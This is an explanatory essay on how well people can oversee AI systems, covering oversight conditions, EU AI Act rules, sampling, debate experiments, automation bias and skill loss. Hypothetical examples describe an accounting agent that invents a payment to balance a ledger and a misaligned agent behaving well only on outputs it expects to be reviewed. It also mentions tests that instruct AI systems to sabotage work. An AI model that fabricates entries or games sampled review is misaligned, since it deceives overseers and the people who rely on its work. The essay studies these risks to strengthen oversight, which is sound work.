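Machines have overtaken the best people in programming contests. At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder. Everyday software work is harder to score because the programmer has to find out what the code should do and fit it into a large existing system.

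*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's October 2026 account of this work. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. These people are salaried engineers, so the company pays for the oversight and has a financial incentive to reduce it when it can.

The 88% figure includes both overseeing and competing, since "contribute" can mean writing part of the code. It is also a share of changes, not of hours worked. Suppose 100 changes used to take an engineer four hours each, or 400 hours in total. If 88 of them now need half an hour of steering and the other 12 need no human work, the total is 44 hours. Human labour has fallen by 89%, even though a person is still involved in 88% of the changes. Demand for engineers would then stay level only if the company wanted about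 nine times as many changes.

DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and attributed the unusually good results of its newest model to more compute and investment. Writing code was evidently not the bottleneck in its research. The bottleneck may have been human steering, or it may have been the supply of compute for experiments, which more engineers wouldn't increase. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was more optimistic in an interview published in late November. According to The News International, he called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains.

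### From four fields to a whole economy

Chess is the only one of the four fields where human oversight seems to be over. It contradicts two common predictions, that a person and a machine together will always beat the machine and that people will lose all their paying customers once a machine is better. But the chess job that survived was competing against other people under rules that exclude machines. Overseeing engines was hardly ever a job. Nickel mentions that players in the 2014 tournament kept their regular jobs and met online three days a week.

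These fields are also a biased sample. People write about chess and radiology partly because those fields still have human experts, and they overlook fields like typesetting, where machines replaced the workers. The timescales differ too. According to Gwern, the chess teams had about a decade, during which few people were working seriously on engines. Mathematicians have had a few months, and some of the world's richest companies are working on the machines that compete with them.

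These fields are a limited guide mainly because machines overtook people in them while most other people kept their wages. Chess sponsors earn their money elsewhere, taxes on other people's work help pay for mathematics departments, and employed people's insurance premiums pay for scans. If machines did most cognitive work better in every field, many of those incomes could shrink at the same time.

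People who lost their jobs would also look for work in fields where people were still wanted. If 25 million Americans joined the nearly 50 million working in Imas's relational categories, spending on that work would have to rise by half to keep pay per worker the same.

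## What human oversight requires and how well people do it

Human oversight works as a safeguard only if the overseer can find a machine's failures and stop them before they do harm. Both are hard when the machine is better at the work than the overseer is.

### Six conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, both of which take time. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and the willingness to act, and there must still be something they can do about the problem.

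Each of these can fail alone. Suppose an accountant oversees an agent that invents a $40,000 customer payment to make a ledger balance, and a bank will use the accounts to decide on a loan. The accountant has everything she needs to oversee the agent except one thing.

| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Access to evidence | She sees the ledger but not the bank statements, and the ledger balances. |
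| Skill | She sees the statements but doesn't realise that the payment should appear on them. |
| Time | She would find the entry in 20 minutes, but she has two minutes for each set of accounts. |
| Authority | She finds the entry, but only a partner can reject the accounts, and he is away. |
| Willingness | She could reject the accounts, but she doesn't want to upset an important client. |
| An intervention that still works | She rejects the accounts the day after the bank pays out the loan. |

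In every row the accountant meets five of the six conditions, and the bank still relies on false accounts. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time. Improving a condition she already meets doesn't make up for the missing one, so more training won't help if she can't see the bank statements.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

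Several people can share the work of oversight. In Gaube and colleagues' example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient. A clinical safety officer tracks the tool's errors across many patients and may notice that it is getting worse, which no single scan would reveal. A committee can then limit the tool to certain groups of patients. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a case where two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also note that nobody may be able to oversee a system of many interacting agents in real time.

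### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, monitor them and interpret their output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

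The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have confirmed it separately, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use any high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

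None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product law already covers. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

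Neither article mentions time, unless "necessary support" includes it, so a company could train an overseer, give her full authority and then allow her two minutes per case. Neither article can make her willing to act, and the law doesn't set a share of errors that she has to catch. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that a regulation can guarantee that an overseer is able to intervene, but not that she can still tell when to do it, since her skill fades without practice.

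### Oversight demand, capacity and the gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to describe how far oversight falls short. They write about companies that use AI to develop AI, but their terms fit any workplace. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight that the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which includes expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. A company may not use all of its capacity, so they define the gap by what it actually achieves:

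oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Suppose an accounting firm's agents produce 1,000 sets of accounts a month, and each needs 20 minutes of checking. Checking them all would take about 333 hours. The firm's accountants could spend 200 hours on this but spend only 120, because the firm gives them other work. Of the 213 hours of checking left undone, 133 are due to a lack of capacity and 80 to capacity the firm doesn't use. Hiring more accountants would help only with the 133. Hours are also a crude measure, because they include time spent by people who can't recognise the errors.

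Chan and colleagues ask what makes the gap grow or shrink. They don't say how much oversight is enough, since people disagree about how much cost and delay it is worth. The gap may grow because agents work faster than people and produce more to review. If agents also speed up AI progress, each decision may matter more. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose touch with the details of the work. The gap may shrink because agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff wouldn't accept. Automating routine tasks can also free staff for oversight, and better agents may make fewer errors.

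The paper proposes 14 measures for finding out which effects are stronger. One is to instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a test environment and record how many attempts the company's overseers and tools catch. Another is to compare how many defects later turn up in work that received more or less review. An accounting firm could run a version of the first test by planting false entries in some of its accounts to learn what share of errors its accountants recognise. It needs to know this before it can rely on checking a sample.

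### What a sample can reveal

Few firms can afford to have a person check everything. If a reviewer takes outputs at random,

chance of finding at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − f × r)ⁿ

where f is the share of outputs that are flawed, r is the share of flaws she recognises when she sees them, and n is the number of outputs she reviews. If 1% of outputs are flawed and she recognises every flaw, reviewing 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 78%, and she would have to review about 600 to get back to 95%.

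Checking a small sample also leaves most flaws in place. If 100 out of 10,000 sets of accounts are flawed, a sample of 300 contains three flawed sets on average, and the other 97 go to clients. The sample is most useful when flaws have a common cause. If she traces one of the three to a badly written instruction, the firm can correct the instruction and recheck every set it affected.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare failures. If one output in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 reviews, even if the reviewer never misses anything. At 20 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

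A clean sample can also mislead. If she finds no flaws in 300 reviews, the rate of flaws she can recognise is probably below 1%, but she has learned nothing about flaws she can't recognise. If r is zero, the formula gives zero however large the sample. The formula also assumes that the agent can't tell which of its outputs she will review. If an agent with misaligned goals could tell, it might behave well only in those outputs.

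### Why checking is sometimes easier than doing

Whether people can recognise flaws in work they couldn't have done themselves depends on the work. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a few minutes, including a child who couldn't have solved it. She only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Checking is easy because the rules fully define a solution and she can apply them one at a time.

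A ten-year plan for a company's expansion abroad can't be checked against such a list of rules. Each part may look sensible even if the parts don't work together, and whether the plan succeeds depends on events that haven't happened yet. To know that the plan is good, the reviewer has to compare it with alternatives, including some she has to think of herself, which takes much the same skill as writing the plan. Experts also find this kind of judgement hard, as their disagreements over the research proposals in the TASTE test showed.

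People also make mistakes when they carry out easy checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who questions an AI model before deciding whether to accept its answer. A false answer can get through because the check is too weak to expose it or because the person does the check incorrectly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, one check misses a false answer at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks all miss it at most 2.7% of the time. But a person who misunderstands the subject may make the same mistake in all three.

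### Splitting up the work

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people judge the work of systems that outperform them. One is to break a task into parts small enough for a person to check. Another is to have an AI model criticise the work, so that the person can judge one suspected error at a time instead of searching for errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the first idea. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. Without help, the majority answer of the people who saw a question was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI model GPT-5-mini.

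The researchers had the model divide each question it was least confident about into roughly nine subtasks. It answered the subtasks it was sure of and left the rest, about a fifth, to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long documents and by 10 points on questions that required looking up facts, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because there were few questions of each type.

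Splitting up the task made no difference when people had to judge whether an AI was behaving deceptively. When the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was deceiving anyone. People who check only the parts they receive depend on whoever divided up the work, which in this case was the model.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the same hard questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

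*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. AI critiques call for similar caution, because a mistaken critique can also come with a confident explanation. An overseer checking accounts probably gets more from a tool that finds a missing bank statement than from one that reports that the accounts are fine.

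### Letting two machines argue

In debate, a more ambitious aid to oversight, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge with less expertise than the debaters could still choose correctly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 human judges in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement. The statements covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). In the main experiment, the judges then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again.

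The researchers made sure that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, so that prior knowledge couldn't explain the results. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other judges heard from a single AI that argued for one of the statements, true or false, and their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Although the debate group started ten points lower than the other group, it finished about nine points higher.

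Debate therefore helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues see the results as support for human oversight and a warning about leaving the judging to weaker AI models. But both models were far more accurate than the people, before and after the debates. The experiment shows that people can learn from a debate on an unfamiliar subject, though it gives an employer who only wants the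 right answer no reason to hire them as judges.

Earlier experiments also favoured debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that human and AI judges were less accurate when they heard from a single adviser who was wrong half the time than when they heard a debate, and that many of the human errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Most people who use AI at work also have one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

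Debate may not keep working as machines improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games that represent different kinds of oversight. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and machine, but success fell in all four games as the machine got stronger.

### People combined with AI

Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight is synergy, which means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The less demanding standards are taking over when the machine fails and detecting its errors.

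Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed the evidence in 2024 and again in October 2026. The first review covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The second, in *AutoAnalysis*, used almost entirely different studies, all of them on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The last two rows give average differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

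| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that a typical person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But in both reviews, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teamwork is getting worse, because the second figure's margin of error includes the first.

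Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new review measured what AI could do alone. The rest, like the Swedish mammography trial, couldn't show how much people add to the AI's performance.

Whether combining people with AI improves results depends on which of the two is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the 2024 review that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one example from that review, described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

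These are averages over very different tasks. The 2024 review found losses mainly when people and AI made decisions together, and gains when they created content. In the new review, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The authors caution that other features of those experiments may explain this result, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work helps.

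The 2026 review is an example of human oversight by sampling. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage. If 10% of the papers contained an error and the checkers recognised every error they saw, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30. If only 1% of the papers contained an error, the chance would be 26%. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their audits as a sanity check and call for larger, independent ones.

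### When a person makes the result worse

An overseer can correct a machine's wrong answers, but she can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Her net effect is

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × s

where e is the share of answers the machine gets wrong, c is the share of those that she corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that she spoils. She lowers accuracy whenever the second term is larger than the first.

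*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how this happens. In it, 192 people each answered four questions, with two possible answers, about medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and got 55% right. They then questioned an AI model for as long as they liked, which raised their accuracy to 71%. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly three of every four questions, so they would have got 75% if they had accepted all its answers.

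The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right, so c was 37.5%. For their total to come to 71%, they must also have got wrong about 100 of the 576 questions the model got right, which puts s at about 18%. Overall, they therefore got fewer questions right than the model alone. Even the 72 overstates their skill, because in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people did what an overseer should do by catching the model contradicting itself or working out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

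Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

The models in these studies are years out of date. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment with more hopeful results, in which people with AI help had beaten both the AI and people working alone. They found that the assisted participants probably succeeded because they had knowledge that the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows.

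Better machines also leave an overseer less room for her own mistakes. An accountant who corrects 80% of a machine's errors still lowers overall accuracy if she changes too many of its right answers to wrong ones. The limit is about 27% of the right answers when the machine is wrong 25% of the time, but only about 0.8% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

She would do less damage if she stepped in only where the machine was likely to be wrong, but that is hard to know in advance. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. The researchers' best method, which chose between the two based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for that gain. On questions about deception, the AI's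 confidence did not indicate whether it was right. People can still add something there, since in one set of deception questions they noticed manipulative social behaviour while the AI noticed technical threats, and the two were about equally accurate.

Lower accuracy doesn't always mean more harm, because some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose a person overseeing an automated payment system can hold payments for a second look. She stops one fraudulent payment of $1 million and wrongly delays 50 legitimate ones, at a cost of $100 each. She has made 49 more wrong decisions than the machine would have made alone, but she has saved her employer $995,000.

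## Why overseers stop checking and how their expertise is lost

An accountant who can find an agent's errors still has to decide how hard to look. Checking takes up her time, while her firm and its clients suffer most of the harm from any error she misses. Even if she tries to check carefully, her attention may lapse after hours of approving work that is nearly always right. Over the years she may also lose the ability to spot errors, and her firm may have trained nobody to replace her.

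### When it pays to skip the check

What a check is worth to the firm can differ from what it is worth to the person who does it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model her side of the decision. She can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. If she delegates, she chooses how much effort, s, to put into checking, from 0 for none to 1 for the most she can do. In the paper's main example, her chance of spotting an error is

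1 − 1 / (1 + 2 × α × s)

where α is her reliability as a checker. Someone with a reliability of 1 spots half of the errors with half the effort, and two-thirds with full effort. When she spots an error, she redoes the task by hand.

The worker gains 8 if the task comes out right and loses 6 if it doesn't. Her employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. She gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. A full check costs her 1. Suppose a task costs her 2.5 to do by hand. Her payoff from doing so is

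0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

and the other payoffs follow in the same way, if she always picks the checking effort that suits her best.

| | Tasks right | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, no checks | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, weak checker (reliability 0.3) | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| AI, strong checker (reliability 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who can't spot the AI's errors still delegates to it. She loses 1.4 on average from the extra failures but saves 2.5 in effort, while her employer loses 2.6 from the same failures and saves only 0.75. The strong checker finds 58% of the AI's errors, and both she and her employer gain. The weak checker finds 23%, which is enough for her to benefit from checking, but her employer is worse off than before it had AI. With these numbers, the employer gains from AI only if the worker's reliability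 is above about 0.37.

In this model, the worker knows exactly how often the machine is right and does what is best for her, so her choices do not result from carelessness or a mistaken view of the machine.

### Sudden switches

A worker in the model delegates either every task or none, because whichever choice is better for one task is better for all of them. A small improvement in the AI can therefore move her from doing every task by hand to delegating them all. For example, if she can't spot errors at all and the AI gets 56% of tasks right, she works by hand, because that gives her a payoff of 2.0 and delegating would give her 1.84. If the AI improves to 58%, delegating gives her 2.12, so she hands over everything. The share of tasks done correctly then drops from 75% to 58%, and her employer's payoff drops from 6.75 to 3.08. The AI must get about 72% of tasks right before the employer's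 payoff returns to 6.75.

Training her to check better can backfire in the same way. Suppose doing a task by hand costs her only 1.25. When her reliability at checking rises from just below 0.25 to just above it, she switches from doing the work herself to delegating it and checking a little, and her employer's payoff falls from about 7.1 to about 6.2.

Real workers probably switch less abruptly. When Huang and colleagues' model includes a cost that rises with the share of work a person delegates, some workers delegate only part of it. Employers still lose when workers who are poor at checking delegate.

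### Better machines and fewer checks

The strong checker also checks less as the AI improves. She finds 58% of its errors when it gets 65% of tasks right, but only 21% when it gets 90% right. Once it is right more than about 94% of the time, she stops checking. At 95%, the benefit she gets from the first bit of checking is worth only 80% of the effort.

With these numbers, her decision to stop checking does little harm. Unchecked work from the 95% machine gives her a payoff of 7.3 and her employer 12.7, far more than either got from checked work from the 65% machine. The employer would still prefer that she find 60% of the remaining errors, because that would raise its payoff to about 13.0.

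But the model gives every failure the same cost. An accountant who stops checking because 95% of the accounts are right also stops looking for the one false entry in 10,000 that would bankrupt a client. The calculation also leaves out losses to anyone other than her and her employer, such as a bank that made a loan because of false accounts.

One remedy is to pay her for checking as well as for results. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 for a full check and proportionally less for a partial one. The weak checker then finds 31% of the errors instead of 23%, and her employer's payoff after paying the reward rises from 6.25 to 6.56, still below the 6.75 it had before AI. With the 95% machine, the same reward is slightly too small to make even the strong checker start checking. The employer must also be able to observe checking. If it can observe only the time she spends, it may pay her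 for time when she isn't checking.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible and have not tested the model's predictions. But they show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions for 17 patients when working alone and for 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so for 14 patients. The clinician took a third less time with the AI. Someone who gives up some accuracy to save effort would show this pattern, but a difference of two patients could easily be chance.

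### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People often misjudge how reliable a machine is, which can do more damage than a careful calculation of costs. If the strong checker believed the 65% machine was right 95% of the time, she would stop checking it, and her employer's payoff would fall from 8.5 to 4.9.

Automation bias has much the same effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on it and connects it to AI agents. The paper also describes anchoring, where people agree with a suggestion more readily if they see it before forming their own view. An accountant who would have estimated that 9% of customers won't pay will tend to settle on a figure near 4% if she first sees an agent's estimate of 4%.

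Agents also weaken oversight by repeatedly asking for permission. After many requests to open a file or post an entry, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Each request is meant as a safeguard, but when nearly all of them are harmless, users get used to clicking yes.

Users also lose situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what is happening in the system they oversee. An accountant who keeps a client's books herself knows that the client changed banks in March. If an agent keeps them, she may not know this when it asks her to approve an odd transfer in April. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose research Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that experienced programmers who oversee coding agents become distant from the code they have to review. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would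 do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are sensible most of the time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or no test covers what went wrong.

Rare errors are harder to spot, even for people who are trying to find them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking accounts is different from searching images, but if the same thing happens to auditors, they will miss a larger share of a machine's errors when it makes fewer of them.

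Careless approvals may also make the machines worse, because developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals rewards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it. It can arise without anyone intending it if developers treat approval as a sign of good work.

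### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for inattention, such as planting known errors in an agent's output, but don't test them. Suppose an accountant reviews 100 sets of accounts a week and one contains a real error. If her firm plants errors in nine others, she finds something wrong in up to one set in ten, so she has a reason to stay alert. After ten weeks and 90 planted errors, the firm can estimate the share of errors she catches to within about ten percentage points. It would learn much less from the ten real errors, because it wouldn't know which ones she had missed.

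Some evidence suggests this could work. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. This kept them from drifting towards answering that nothing was there when targets became rare again. But it also leads to more false alarms, because people who are readier to see a target also see more that don't exist.

Planted errors would also help with incentives, since a firm can reward an accountant for the ones she catches instead of the hours she spends checking. But she may learn to recognise the sort of error her firm plants, and the firm can only plant errors it has thought of. It must also remove them all before the accounts go to the client.

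Other remedies reduce the load on people's attention. An agent can finish a whole unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the overseer makes one considered decision instead of 50 quick ones. Firms can set limits within which the agent needs no permission, impose breaks, and rotate people between overseeing and other work. To counter anchoring, the accountant can write down her own estimate of unpaid debts before she sees the agent's, but doing part of the job herself uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues add that, on early evidence, users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance, so software companies that sell to them have a reason to leave such features out.

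Monitoring overseers has drawbacks too. A firm can track whether an overseer is spending less time on each review while her approval rate stays the same, which suggests that she has stopped reading. But the same records can count against her in promotion decisions, and she can hide the change by leaving each file open for longer.

### The irony of automation

Overseers also lose skills they stop using, and the breaks that restore their attention don't bring those skills back. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for the cases it can't handle. Those cases demand more skill than the routine ones, yet the operator gets less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades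 the overseer" when people supervise AI agents.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of operators hides the problem, because they learned the work by hand before the machines arrived and can step in when something goes wrong. Their successors won't have that experience. By the same reasoning, even if today's senior accountants oversee agents well, accountants who begin their careers as overseers may not.

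Few studies have yet measured skill loss from AI. The best known, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), covers four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help find growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

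The drop of six percentage points is probably not chance, but it may have causes other than AI. The study had no comparison group of centres without the tool. The four centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI, against 795), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. It is unclear from the figures whether doctors had lost some skill or had got used to a machine that pointed things out and looked less carefully when it was off. Such a habit might disappear in a week. And the study measured how well doctors find growths on their own, not how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

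Mitchell and colleagues also cite even weaker evidence of skill loss, such as reduced connectivity in the brains of people who write essays with AI. Less brain activity during a task may only mean that the task has become easier. The case for skill loss rests mostly on the general fact that people get worse at things they stop doing. How fast this happens to experts is an open question.

### Practice without the machine

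Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators where that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who oversee agents, and suggest rotating them between assisted and unassisted versions of a task.

Practising by hand greatly reduces output when the machine is much faster. Suppose an accountant can check 24 sets of machine-prepared accounts a day or prepare two by hand. She gets through 120 sets in a five-day week of checking, but only 98 if she spends one of those days working by hand. Her firm gives up 18% of her weekly output to protect her skill. The benefit comes years later, and a rival firm may get it if she changes jobs. Competing firms will therefore tend to drop this kind of practice unless clients, insurers or regulators ask for it.

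Nobody yet knows how much practice without AI is enough. In the colonoscopy study, the Polish doctors kept doing many examinations without AI, but their results in those examinations still fell. If AI was the cause, regular unassisted work didn't fully protect their skills, at least over three months.

### The missing junior loop

Practice can preserve an expert's skill, but somebody has to become an expert first. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating routine work destroys the training ground for future overseers, a problem they call the missing junior loop. In their model, society's stock of expertise, S, changes each year by

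δ × E^γ × (P + σ × M)^(1 − γ) − d × S

where E is the time people spend in education, P is the time they spend doing routine work, and M is the time they spend in simulated practice. The fidelity σ, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. The weight γ is how much of a skill comes from theory, d is the rate at which expertise fades or retires, and δ sets the scale.

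This formula multiplies education by practice, so no amount of schooling makes up for having no practice at all. Suppose agents take over 90% of the routine work, schooling stays the same and there is no simulation. If γ is 0.3, for a skill that people mostly learn by doing, they gain new expertise at only 20% of the old rate. If γ is 0.7, as it might be in a theoretical subject, they gain it at 50%.

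The damage takes a long time to show. If 5% of expertise disappears each year and γ is 0.3, society still has 69% of its original expertise after ten years, though this eventually falls to 20%. A firm that stopped training juniors today might have no trouble finding overseers until the late 2030s.

The formula doesn't count the time juniors spend checking the agents' work as practice, which implies that a trainee who reviews a thousand sets of accounts under a good supervisor learns nothing. This is too pessimistic, because she will see more errors in a year than a trainee who prepares accounts by hand, if someone shows her the ones she missed. She may learn less about how honest accounts are prepared. Catalini and colleagues haven't measured either effect.

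The routine work that junior employees did used to offset part of the cost of training them. Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, writes in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that AI has cut this subsidy. Suppose a junior accountant costs $60,000 a year and takes up $10,000 of her seniors' time, but does $50,000 worth of reconciliations. Training her costs the firm $20,000 a year. If an AI agent can do the same reconciliations for $2,000, her work is worth only $2,000 to the firm, and training her costs $68,000. The firm might still pay that if she were sure to stay, but once trained she can leave for a competitor that trained nobody.

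Decisions that made sense for each employer then hurt employers as a group. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta similarly conclude that employers who automate enough junior office jobs will eventually be hurt as well. They draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that productivity growth is partly a by-product of experience.

### Young workers in the payroll data

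The best evidence on whether firms are already hiring fewer juniors comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use 3.5 to 5 million of its payroll records each month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI language models could do or speed up, and compare workers of different ages.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

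The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Both details fit the missing junior loop well. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI to help with their own work. Firms might have kept more juniors if juniors had accepted lower wages in return for training, but base pay in the exposed occupations has hardly adjusted.

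Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and they list three weaknesses in their evidence. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, so something else that affects graduates may explain part of it. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys.

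The timing also casts doubt on whether AI caused the fall in jobs for young software engineers and customer service workers. A paper from the Economic Innovation Group (2026) points out that the fall had begun within six months of ChatGPT's launch. In that time, firms would have had to decide that a chatbot could replace junior staff, secure it, connect it to their systems and reorganise their work, which the paper argues is implausible. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews the wider literature and concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

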